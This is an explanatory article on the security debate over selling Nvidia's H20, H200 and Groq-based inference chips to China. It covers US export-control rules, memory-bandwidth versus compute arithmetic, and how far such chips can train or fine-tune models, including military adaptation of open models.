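# Security Risks of Selling AI Inference Chips to Military Rivals

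## What is an inference chip, and which ones have been sold to China?

An inference chip is a computer processor that is better at running finished AI models than at building new ones. The best-known example is the H20, which the American company Nvidia designed for Chinese customers after US rules barred its stronger products from China. Since 2022, successive US governments have tried to keep the most capable AI processors from China, partly because its military might use them, but have at times allowed sales of less capable ones. The debate over those sales is about how useful a less capable chip still is to a rival's military.

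China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answers to the Communist Party. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the party presses civilian companies and universities to share technology with the PLA. The PLA may therefore be able to get access to a chip held by a Chinese internet company, although the policy alone doesn't prove where any particular chip went.

### Training a model and running it

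A laptop's main processor is a general-purpose chip that works through a few streams of instructions very quickly. Nearly all of an AI model's computation is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do them at the same time. Such a chip is called an accelerator, or AI chip. Most accelerators in use today descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images on a screen.

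In practice, a model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, and training means setting them. The computer feeds the model a piece of data, compares the output with the right answer, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would have reduced the error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats these steps many times. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. During this stage, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which can take thousands of accelerators weeks or months.

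Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller scale. A developer trains an existing model further on data for a particular job, such as teaching a general image model to tell one type of ship from another. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the parameters towards those that scored well, so the developer doesn't need a stock of right answers. Simulated robots learn to walk this way, and language models learn to solve mathematics problems.

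Inference is the use of a trained model. The model's parameters stay fixed while it turns an input into an output, such as a paragraph of text, a label on an object in a video frame or a command to a motor. One run takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a popular model may run millions of times a day, so the total can be very large.

Training and inference overlap more than their definitions suggest, as the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, pointed out in a paper on the H20 in the spring of 2025. Developers run existing models to write synthetic data for training new ones. In reinforcement learning, a model is trained on scored attempts at a task, and it has to be run to produce each attempt. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, give better answers if they compute for longer before replying. IFP concluded that inference chips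 had become critical to building frontier models as well as to serving them. It was campaigning to stop H20 sales at the time, but the technical observation holds whether or not one agrees with that policy.

### Three kinds of hardware

People use "inference chip" to mean three different products: a cut-down data-centre GPU, a chip designed specifically for inference, and a small computer installed on board a machine.

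The H20 is a cut-down data-centre GPU from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which also includes the H100. Nvidia lowered its arithmetic speed to fit under the limits in US export rules but kept the fast memory that matters when running a model. According to figures IFP published in 2025, the H20 is 20% faster at inference than the H100, a stronger chip that US rules barred from China at the time. IFP's figures also show that the H20 is not particularly fast at training, although nothing in the hardware prevents an owner from using it for that.

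The language processing unit, or LPU, is a dedicated inference chip that Groq, an American start-up, designed solely to run language models. Nvidia obtained the technology through a $20 billion deal, according to *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*, Nvidia designed its current version as a co-processor to work alongside GPUs from its newest platform, Vera Rubin. The LPU handles decoding, the stage at which a language model writes out its answer piece by piece. The product, called Groq 3 LPX, had reached full production by August 2026, according to *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026).

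Nvidia's Jetson is an edge module, a single board with a processor, a small GPU and memory that fits inside a robot, drone or vehicle and runs off the machine's own battery. It is far weaker than a data-centre chip, but because it is on board, the machine can keep working without a radio link to a data centre. Chinese robot makers have bought Jetsons as ordinary commercial parts, while most of the debate in Washington has been about data-centre chips.

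The H200 is a full-strength member of Nvidia's Hopper family, not an inference chip in any of these senses. A Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), describes it as a processor for both training and running advanced models, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* says the whole Hopper line is designed to speed up training. The H200 is included here because its sale raised the same dispute. Nvidia had newer and better chips by the time the US government allowed H200 sales to China, so officials could again permit a sale while holding back the best hardware. But arguments based on the H20's weakness at training do not apply to the H200.

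### The H20, 2022 to 2025

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, stopped sales of the leading AI accelerators to China. Nvidia then slightly modified its H100 to comply with the new rule and sold the result as the H800. According to IFP, Chinese companies could buy the H800 for nearly seven months before BIS tightened the rule in October 2023 and blocked it too. Nvidia reduced performance further to produce the H20. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models startled American policymakers in early 2025, had trained them largely on Nvidia chips. IFP states that the vast majority of those chips were H800s and H20s that Nvidia had sold freely.

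By that spring, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than $16 billion worth of H20s. IFP, a think tank, estimated that this amounted to about 1.3 million chips, or roughly $12,300 each. By the same estimate, China already had about a million H20s, so filling the orders would have more than doubled its stock. The 1.3 million figure counts chips ordered, not delivered.

IFP also based a legal argument on the size of the orders. US rules forbid the export of such chips to China for use in a "supercomputer", which the rules define by performance. IFP calculated that the three buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres, with fewer than about 2,700 H20s in each, to stay below that threshold. IFP thought this very unlikely, because companies that run AI at scale have strong reasons to concentrate their hardware. That argument rested on an inference about what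 the buyers would do, but IFP also argued that Tencent had probably broken the limit already, since it seemed to have trained a large model on H20s.

In April 2025, shortly after the paper appeared, Nvidia disclosed that the government had intervened, blocking any orders not yet shipped. According to a later IFP note, the government acted under the same supercomputer restriction.

About three months later, in July, the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences after all. In August the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15% of the proceeds. But Fortune (2025) reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors late that month that the government had not yet published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect. Nvidia left the H20 out of its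 forecast for the quarter, but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if "geopolitical" issues were settled.

When H20 sales in China ended, the US government was willing to allow them. Chinese officials had blocked purchases of the chip, as Tom's Hardware recounts. In NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held in November, chief financial officer Colette Kress reported quarterly revenue of $57 billion. The H20 brought in about $50 million of that, less than a thousandth, according to VectorShift's summary of the call, which adds that the large orders Nvidia had hoped for never came.

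### The H200, December 2025 to December 2026

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The government collects the fee as a tariff. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, and the chips incur the tariff when they pass through the United States on their way to China.

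BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. Until then it had reviewed applications to export such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless the applicant could show an unusual reason for approval. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, subject to conditions on supply, testing and customer screening. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the change in a press statement, saying that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

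By May the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but that the number was "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The report also mentions three more approved buyers, including a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE.

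Beijing was again the obstacle, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology even as they ran short of computing power. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that in August Beijing loosened its import block enough for ByteDance and Tencent to take their first deliveries. The US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing's concession was narrow, and most of these chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

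By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, according to Reuters reporting in The Express Tribune. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, a little over 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter.

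The two figures are hard to reconcile. Even at about $12,300 per chip, the price IFP's conversion implies for the much weaker H20, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 200,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have booked many of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the count of 600,000 may be too high. The revenue figure deserves more weight because it comes from a company's accounts, but it doesn't show how many chips are physically in Hong Kong.

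On 17 November 2026 Kress, by now interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's resignation, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She gave no reason, and did not say whether the halt was permanent. NVIDIA's forecast for the current quarter, which runs to the end of January, also includes no such sales. Her statement is firmer evidence than the forecast that licensed Hopper sales are at a standstill going into December 2026, because in August NVIDIA had also assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China for the coming quarter, and then sold $2.4 billion worth. A new BIS rule that took effect on 19 November extends licensing to data centres abroad that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

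### Reports of a Groq-based chip for China

The press reported twice in 2026 that Nvidia was preparing to sell Groq-based chips in China, and Nvidia denied it both times. Huang called the first report "totally false" two days after it came out in March.

In August, Liu gave more detail in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*, an article in the technology publication The Information. Liu cited two Nvidia employees who said that small-batch shipments would begin by the end of the year and that several Chinese customers had already ordered the chip, a variant of the Groq 3 LPU. According to these employees, its silicon was the same as in the version sold elsewhere, because the chip already complied with US export rules. Nvidia had changed the software, because the LPU shares its work with a GPU and China cannot buy the Vera Rubin GPUs that Nvidia built it to accompany. Engineers had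 rewritten the program that divides the work so that the LPU could run beside processors available in China.

Nvidia called the report incorrect. A spokesperson said on 20 August that the company was not currently selling LPUs in China and was not planning a version specifically for that market. *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, carries the same statement. As Tom's Hardware noted, this is narrower than what Huang had said in March. Shipments due to begin by the end of the year would not count as current sales, and a company might not regard a chip with unchanged silicon and different software as a China-specific product. But the spokesperson did reject the whole story, and two anonymous employees are weak evidence for it. Neither side has pointed to a delivered chip or named a customer.

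The report matters, if it is right, because an LPU that already complies with US export rules would not need the presidential decision, new rule and individual licences that the H200 needed before it could be shipped to China. It would still need Beijing's consent, and in August it was unclear whether that would be given.

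## Why can a chip that is slow at training be fast at running models?

The H20 has much slower arithmetic than the H100 but faster memory. Much of training depends on how many calculations a chip can do each second, as does part of the work of running a language model, so the H20 is slow at both. The rest of the work of running a model depends on how quickly the chip can read its own memory, which the H20 does fast.

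### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and answers a user in two stages. The first stage, prefill, processes the user's prompt. The chip has the whole prompt from the start, so it can fetch a block of parameters from memory once and apply it to every token in the prompt, perhaps thousands of them, before fetching the next block. Because the chip does so much arithmetic for each byte it reads, prefill is usually compute-bound, meaning that the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs.

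In the second stage, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the chip has to run the whole model again for each one. The memory inside the processor holds only tens of megabytes, while a large model takes up many gigabytes, so the chip must reread the parameters from its main memory for every token. It then does just one multiplication and one addition with each parameter. Engineers call this work memory-bound because memory bandwidth limits its speed, leaving the arithmetic units idle most of the time.

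Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them for any one token. When serving a single user, the chip reads only these active parameters. It must also read the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them. The cache grows with the length of the conversation.

Whether a task is compute-bound or memory-bound depends on the chip as well as the task. The ratio of a chip's arithmetic speed to its memory bandwidth is the number of operations it can do in the time it takes to read one byte. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Yihua Liu, 2026) calculates this ratio as about 74 for the H20 and 590 for the H100, using 8-bit numbers. Tasks that need fewer operations per byte than the chip's ratio are memory-bound on that chip, and tasks that need more are compute-bound. Decoding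 for one user needs about two, because an 8-bit parameter is one byte and the chip does two operations with it. That is far below both chips' ratios, so the H20's weak arithmetic hardly matters. Prefill needs around a thousand, which is above both ratios, so the H20 is at a severe disadvantage.

*The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that lowering an H200's clock speed, which slows its arithmetic, also slows prefill. But in decode for a single user, memory limits how fast the large multiplications run at any clock speed.

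### The three chips compared

NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. The table gives the rate without skipping, which is half as high. The H20 figures come from *Together with SGLang* (2025) by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who run large numbers of H20s at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

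| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| Arithmetic speed at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | 148 | 989 | 989 |
| Memory size | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Link speed between chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

According to the Institute for Progress, the H100 and H200 have the same processor die and differ only in memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the H200 as an upgrade aimed at decode. Nvidia also made a version of the H20 with 141 GB of memory.

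### One user and a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and each takes up 8 bits, or one byte. The chip must read 70 GB to write one token. Dividing its bandwidth by 70 GB gives the highest number of tokens it could write each second for one user:

- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 = about 57 tokens per second
- H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 = about 48 tokens per second
- H200: 4,800 ÷ 70 = about 69 tokens per second

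The H20's ceiling of 57 tokens per second is 19% higher than the H100's, although the H100 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so at these speeds the H20 would use less than 3% of its arithmetic capacity and the H100 about a third of 1%.

This is very close to IFP's figure of 20%, which goes back to a 2023 estimate. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) put the lead at over 20% before the chip had entered mass production. The figure is reasonable for decode with few users, but doesn't hold for inference in general.

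A long prompt can make the H20 slower overall than the H100, because the H20 takes longer over prefill, the step in which the model reads the prompt. At their full rated speeds, an H20 would take about 0.95 seconds to read a 2,000-token prompt with this model, and an H100 about 0.14 seconds. If the model then wrote 500 tokens, the H20 would finish first, in 9.7 seconds against 10.6. With a 20,000-token prompt and an answer of the same length, the H20 would need about 18 seconds and the H100 about 12. On this simplified arithmetic, the H20 is faster only when the prompt is less than about eight times as long as the answer. It would be better suited to answering short questions at length than to summarizing long documents in a line.

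Real chips also fall short of the bandwidth ceiling. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each serving one user, on four Nvidia chips. In the main test, an H100 reached only 27% of its theoretical limit, while an L4, a small card with less than a tenth of the bandwidth, reached about 81%. One cause was the time the server's main processor took to start each of the many small calculations. When Chen recorded the sequence of calculations and replayed it as a unit, the L4 ran only 3% faster and the H100 about 26% faster, which was still far below its ceiling. Such delays should matter less for a 70-billion-parameter model, because reading the parameters takes much longer, but they would tend to shrink the H20's 19% lead.

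LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (August 2026) reported results for a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on the 141 GB version of the H20. A server with eight of these chips generated up to 271 tokens per second for a single user, against a reported 384 on Nvidia's B300. The engineers had tuned their software heavily for the H20, which probably flatters it in this comparison, but the B300 was only 1.42 times as fast despite having 1.67 times the H20's bandwidth and about 46 times its peak arithmetic speed at the precisions used.

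### Many users at once

A company that serves a chatbot to the public rarely runs it for one person at a time. It groups requests into a batch, so that the chip reads a block of parameters once and uses it to write the next token for every user in the batch. *RoofLang* (2026) gives the memory traffic for each token as:

(P + B × K) ÷ B

Here P is the size of the parameters the chip reads, B is the number of users and K is the size of one user's KV cache. As B grows, each read of the parameters serves more users, but the chip still has to read a separate cache for each user.

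Batching raises the number of calculations per byte, so with enough users the work becomes compute-bound. For the 70-billion-parameter model, ignoring the caches, the H20 reaches that point at about 37 users, where its total output peaks at about 2,100 tokens per second. The H100 is slightly slower at 37 users, but it overtakes the H20 at about 45 and doesn't reach its own limit until nearly 300. At that limit, it produces 6.7 times as many tokens per second as the H20, which is the ratio of their arithmetic speeds.

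Including the caches keeps the work memory-bound with more users, which favours the H20. A mixture-of-experts model has the same effect, because different users need different experts. Liu modelled a 671-billion-parameter model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token. A batch of 64 users would need about 87% of the experts in each layer, so the chip would have to read most of the model while doing only a small part of the arithmetic. With 8,000 tokens of context per user, Liu estimated that 16 H20s would become compute-bound at roughly 225 users. In one common arrangement, they would run out of memory for the caches first, at about 70 users. Liu calculated these limits and had not yet tested them against measured speeds.

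In Ant Group's tests, Zhang and colleagues measured 423 tokens per second per chip when each H20 handled a batch of 12 requests, or about 35 for each user. With 48 requests, the chip's total rose to 714, but each user got only about 15. Quadrupling the batch size raised total output by about 70%, though the software settings also differed slightly between the two tests. The gains tapered off as both arithmetic and communication between chips neared their limits.

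The H100 is clearly faster at this kind of service. An eight-H20 server at Ant Group processed 16,500 input tokens per second and generated 5,700. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that an eight-H100 server in a larger cluster processed 52,300 and generated 22,300. The H100 figures are roughly three and four times as high, but that test used different software and prompts half as long, so the true ratio is uncertain. If it is close to three or four, the H20 is slower at serving many users than the 20% claim suggests, but considerably faster than its arithmetic speed suggests.

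### Fitting a large model into one server

A model's parameters have to fit in memory before a chip can use them. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but the next token may require any of them, so all of them have to be in memory.

DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB at 8 bits each. Chips usually come in servers of eight. Eight H20s have 768 GB of memory between them, which leaves 97 GB for caches and working space. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB and hold the model easily, but eight H100s have only 640 GB, so it doesn't fit. A single eight-H20 server, the configuration that appears in some PLA tenders, could therefore run R1 at 8-bit precision when an eight-H100 server could not.

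The owner of the H100s could add a second server, but data moves much more slowly between servers than within one. In Ant Group's system, each H20 could exchange data with the others in its server at 900 GB/s, while all eight chips shared about 200 GB/s in each direction through the network cards leading out of the server. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran prefill for R1 on single servers of eight H20s. They used two servers for decode, so one server isn't always the best choice even with H20s.

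Compressing the parameters to 4 bits would also solve the problem for the H100, because the model would then need only about 336 GB. Engineers now use compression widely, although it can make a model less accurate. The H20's extra memory is therefore convenient for some models but not a permanent advantage.

More memory can also make a chip faster by leaving room for a larger batch. NVIDIA advertises the H200 as 1.9 times as fast as the H100 on Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, although the H200's bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high. In that comparison, the H100 served 8 requests at once and the H200 served 32.

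### How the export rules measure a chip

US export rules measure arithmetic speed by total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC × b

MAC is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several lengths, the rule uses whichever gives the highest TPP, and it ignores the gain from skipping zeros. The speeds in the table already count both operations, so the calculation is simple:

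- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, because its extra memory doesn't enter into the formula.

The original rule of October 2022 covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 GB/s. Nvidia could therefore comply by slowing only the link, as it did with the H800, which had the H100's full 8-bit speed but a 400 GB/s link. After BIS closed that route in 2023, Nvidia gave the H20 slower arithmetic and restored the link to 900 GB/s.

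The later rule replaced link speed with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. This makes it harder to avoid the limits by selling many small, efficient chips. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the rule covers a chip that meets any one of these tests:

- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2

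A chip with a density of 5.92 or more falls into a stricter category. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just over 1% below the 2,400 threshold. If its die has the same area as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, its density is about 2.9, which is 9% below the limit in the last test, so it narrowly passes every test. The H100 fails them all, with a density of about 19.

None of these tests covers memory size or bandwidth. A separate rule restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. But that rule exempts HBM that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese company could buy an H20 with its memory attached even where it could not have bought the same kind of memory separately.

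### Adding memory to the rules

In its April 2025 paper, IFP proposed two ways to close this gap. BIS could restrict any data-centre AI chip packaged with HBM that the rules already control as a separate part, or it could make memory bandwidth a criterion alongside TPP and performance density. IFP noted that the first would reuse existing definitions, while the second would be easier to adjust as technology changed.

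Either would have covered the H20 if BIS had set the bandwidth threshold at or below 4.0 TB/s, but might not cover every chip that is good at decode. Groq's LPU, for example, is designed to keep parameters in memory built into the processor, so it doesn't depend on HBM. A rule would have to define bandwidth broadly to include such a chip. Buyers could also spread a model across more chips with lower bandwidth, although they would spend more on equipment and electricity.

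The January 2026 rule uses memory bandwidth to define which chips BIS may now consider for sale. BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s, if the exporter meets the other conditions. DRAM is the ordinary type of main memory, and BIS's definition includes both HBM in the chip's package and memory outside it. Applicants must also report link speed and the amount of memory packaged with the chip. The rule sets no maximum for either, but an American laboratory must confirm the specifications.

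The H200 and H20 are both well below the two ceilings. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both ceilings, with a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s and a TPP of at least 36,000, based on the 16-bit speed listed in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. BIS adopted the measure IFP had recommended, but set the limit more than 60% above the bandwidth of the chip IFP wanted to stop.

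The choice of measure can change which chip looks more dangerous. President Trump refused to let China buy the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell design. The H200 he later approved has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, measured by arithmetic speed. Its memory bandwidth is only 20% higher, so a Chinese company that already had H20s would gain little speed per chip when generating answers for a few users. It would gain far more in prefill, large batches and training.

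## Can inference chips be used to train and fine-tune models?

An H20 can run the same training programs as an H100, but how useful it is depends on the type of training. Pretraining a large model on H20s takes thousands of chips and many months, while fine-tuning a small model takes one server a few hours. Reinforcement learning is in between, because a large part of it is inference.

### What training needs beyond inference

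When a model runs, data passes through it once, from input to output. Engineers call this the forward pass, and it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training adds a backward pass. The computer starts from the error in the output and works back through the model layer by layer, calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the error. That number is the parameter's gradient. The backward pass takes about four operations per parameter for each token: two to carry the error back a layer and two to calculate the gradients. This gives a standard estimate for the whole job:

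operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count toward training compute. The training text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once, as it does in prefill. Training is therefore usually compute-bound, which puts the H20 at a disadvantage.

Training also needs more memory than inference. In a common set-up, each parameter and its gradient take 2 bytes each. The optimiser, the procedure that sets how far each parameter moves, needs about 12 more because it stores a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of past gradients. The total is about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with one or two for inference. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 GB to train and 14 GB or less to run. During training, the chip must also store intermediate results from the forward pass until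 the backward pass has used them.

Few large models fit on one chip under these conditions, so developers divide them across several. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) split the parameters, gradients and optimiser state of a 32-billion-parameter model across their training chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, that model would need about 512 GB of memory. Chips that share a model have to exchange data constantly, and chips that work on different batches of text have to combine their gradients before each update. In both cases, chips have to wait for one another when the links between them are slow.

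Of these three things, Nvidia cut only the arithmetic speed in the H20, which has more memory and faster links than the H800.

### Pretraining on H20s

DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1, shows how large that handicap is. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollArt*, list the H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers as 989.5 trillion operations per second, which is 6.7 times the H20's. No training run reaches the peak. If both chips managed 40% of it, the run would take:

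- 2,048 H800s: about 47 days
- 2,048 H20s: about 314 days

The first estimate can be checked against DeepSeek's own account, which IFP cites in an appendix. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. The main text of the IFP paper gives four months, which fits neither DeepSeek's account nor the calculation. Working with 8-bit numbers would double the peak speed of both chips, so the ratio between them would not change.

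DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to finish in 47 days. At roughly $12,300 each, they would have cost about $170 million. Pretraining at this scale on H20s is therefore expensive for one laboratory but possible, since 13,700 chips is only 1.4% of the million H20s that IFP thought China had by early 2025. A run ten times as large would need about 137,000 H20s to finish in the same time, or about 14% of that stock.

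The true penalty may be larger than the ratio of peak speeds. In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of training on rented H20s and H800s, at $1.85 and $5.28 per chip per hour. The H800 was 3.12 times as cost-efficient, so each H800 trained about 8.9 times as fast as each H20, compared with 6.7 times based on peak speeds. The researchers attributed some of the gap to the difficulty of coordinating many slow chips. At a ratio of 8.9, the V3 run would take 2,048 H20s about 14 months, and matching the H800s would take around 18,000 H20s. This is only a rough guide to pretraining, because the study measured the training stage of reinforcement learning on models with at most 14 billion parameters.

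They also report that five H20s could not match one H800 in training, although in theory five should provide the same computing power. By the peak speeds above, it takes 6.7 H20s to equal one H800, so at least part of the shortfall is due to slower arithmetic.

A cluster of 2,048 H200s would also need about 47 days for the V3 run, or somewhat less, because the H200 matches the H800 in arithmetic speed and has faster links.

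### Did Tencent pretrain a model on H20s?

IFP cites Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, as an example of a large model that a Chinese company trained on H20s. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active.

IFP pointed to Tencent's public code repository, which mentions H20s in connection with training the model, but acknowledged that the instructions there cover only fine-tuning. According to a copy of the instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Tencent's engineers tested the process on H20s, and fine-tuning the whole model takes at least 32 GPUs. This is good evidence that Tencent had H20s and fine-tuned on them. Pretraining was a separate and far larger job. The engineers also wrote that running the model with 16-bit numbers takes 16 "H800 or H20 GPUs", so Tencent seems to have had both chips and could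 have pretrained on H800s.

IFP adds that an independent analysis confirmed the use of H20s in training, but doesn't describe what the analysis found.

Tencent reportedly used 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train the model. IFP also calculated that a cluster of fewer than about 2,700 H20s, small enough to stay outside the US rule on supercomputers, would have needed four to nine months. It thought the true minimum was much nearer nine, since four months would require the chips to run at 90% of their peak speed. IFP concluded that Tencent had probably built a larger cluster.

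The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that Tencent pretrained on H20s. The evidence for that is thin, though the evidence for fine-tuning on H20s is solid. The dates are also inconclusive. The H20 had not entered mass production in November 2023, and Tencent released the model a year later, so a nine-month run would have had to begin almost as soon as the first chips arrived. Tencent may have built a bigger H20 cluster, as IFP believed, or used other chips.

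### Fine-tuning an existing model

Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words of English:

6 × 7 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is about one 800,000th of the work in the DeepSeek-V3 run. A single server with eight H20s, running at 40% of peak speed, would finish in about two and a half hours. Eight H800s would need about 22 minutes. In pretraining, the same 6.7-fold difference would turn a six-week run into a ten-month one, but here it adds only about two hours. The server also has enough memory, since the model needs 112 GB, less than a sixth of what is available.

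Researchers run real jobs of this size. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) reports fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model in about five hours on one A100, a chip from the generation before Hopper.

#### Low-rank adaptation

For larger models, memory is the first constraint. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 GB, more than the 768 GB in a server of eight H20s. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small added set.

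A model's parameters are arranged in large grids of numbers. For each grid W that the developer wants to adjust, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner grids, B and A:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Training changes only B and A, so the chip needs gradients and optimiser state only for those. The chip still has to run the whole model forwards and carry the error back through it, so LoRA saves a lot of memory but at most about a third of the arithmetic. LoRA also limits how much the model can change, so it suits adapting a model to a task better than teaching it a large new body of knowledge.

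Tencent Cloud, the company's computing service, recommends these numbers of GPUs for fine-tuning with and without LoRA:

| Model | All parameters | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 billion parameters | 2 | 1 |
| 13 billion | 4 | 1 |
| 32 billion | 8 | 2 |
| 70 billion | 16 | 4 |
| Hunyuan-Large (389 billion) | 64 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 or R1 (671 billion) | 256 | not supported |

The service identifies the GPUs only by its own product code. Tencent names the H20 in its instructions for Hunyuan-Large and gives the same minimum of eight for LoRA. For fine-tuning all parameters, it lists 32 rather than 64, because the software moves some data into the servers' slower ordinary memory. In its guide to a newer model, *Hy3-preview*, Tencent again specifies one machine with eight GPUs for LoRA, each with at least 80 GB of memory, which an H20 has.

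With eight H20s, each step of LoRA training on Hunyuan-Large took about 35 seconds. A step covers at most 16,384 tokens at those settings, so 100 million tokens would take about two and a half days. The chips ran at only about a tenth of the speed their arithmetic capacity would allow, but that is still a short time to customise a 389-billion-parameter model. The program saves only the added parameters, in a file far smaller than the model, and the owner can merge them into the original later.

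#### Adapting an open model to a military task

Fine-tuning is the easiest way for a military to train models on inference chips. Tencent, DeepSeek and other developers publish the parameters of their models, so a military laboratory can download a model and skip pretraining, the stage where the H20 is weakest. It could then fine-tune the model to translate radio intercepts or summarize maintenance records, for example. The whole job fits on one server, which can be kept offline in a locked room with the classified data.

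Fine-tuning on inference chips is also very hard to detect. A server that fine-tunes a model at night and answers questions by day looks the same from outside as one that only answers questions. Large-scale pretraining is easier to detect because it requires thousands of chips in one place and enough power to run them.

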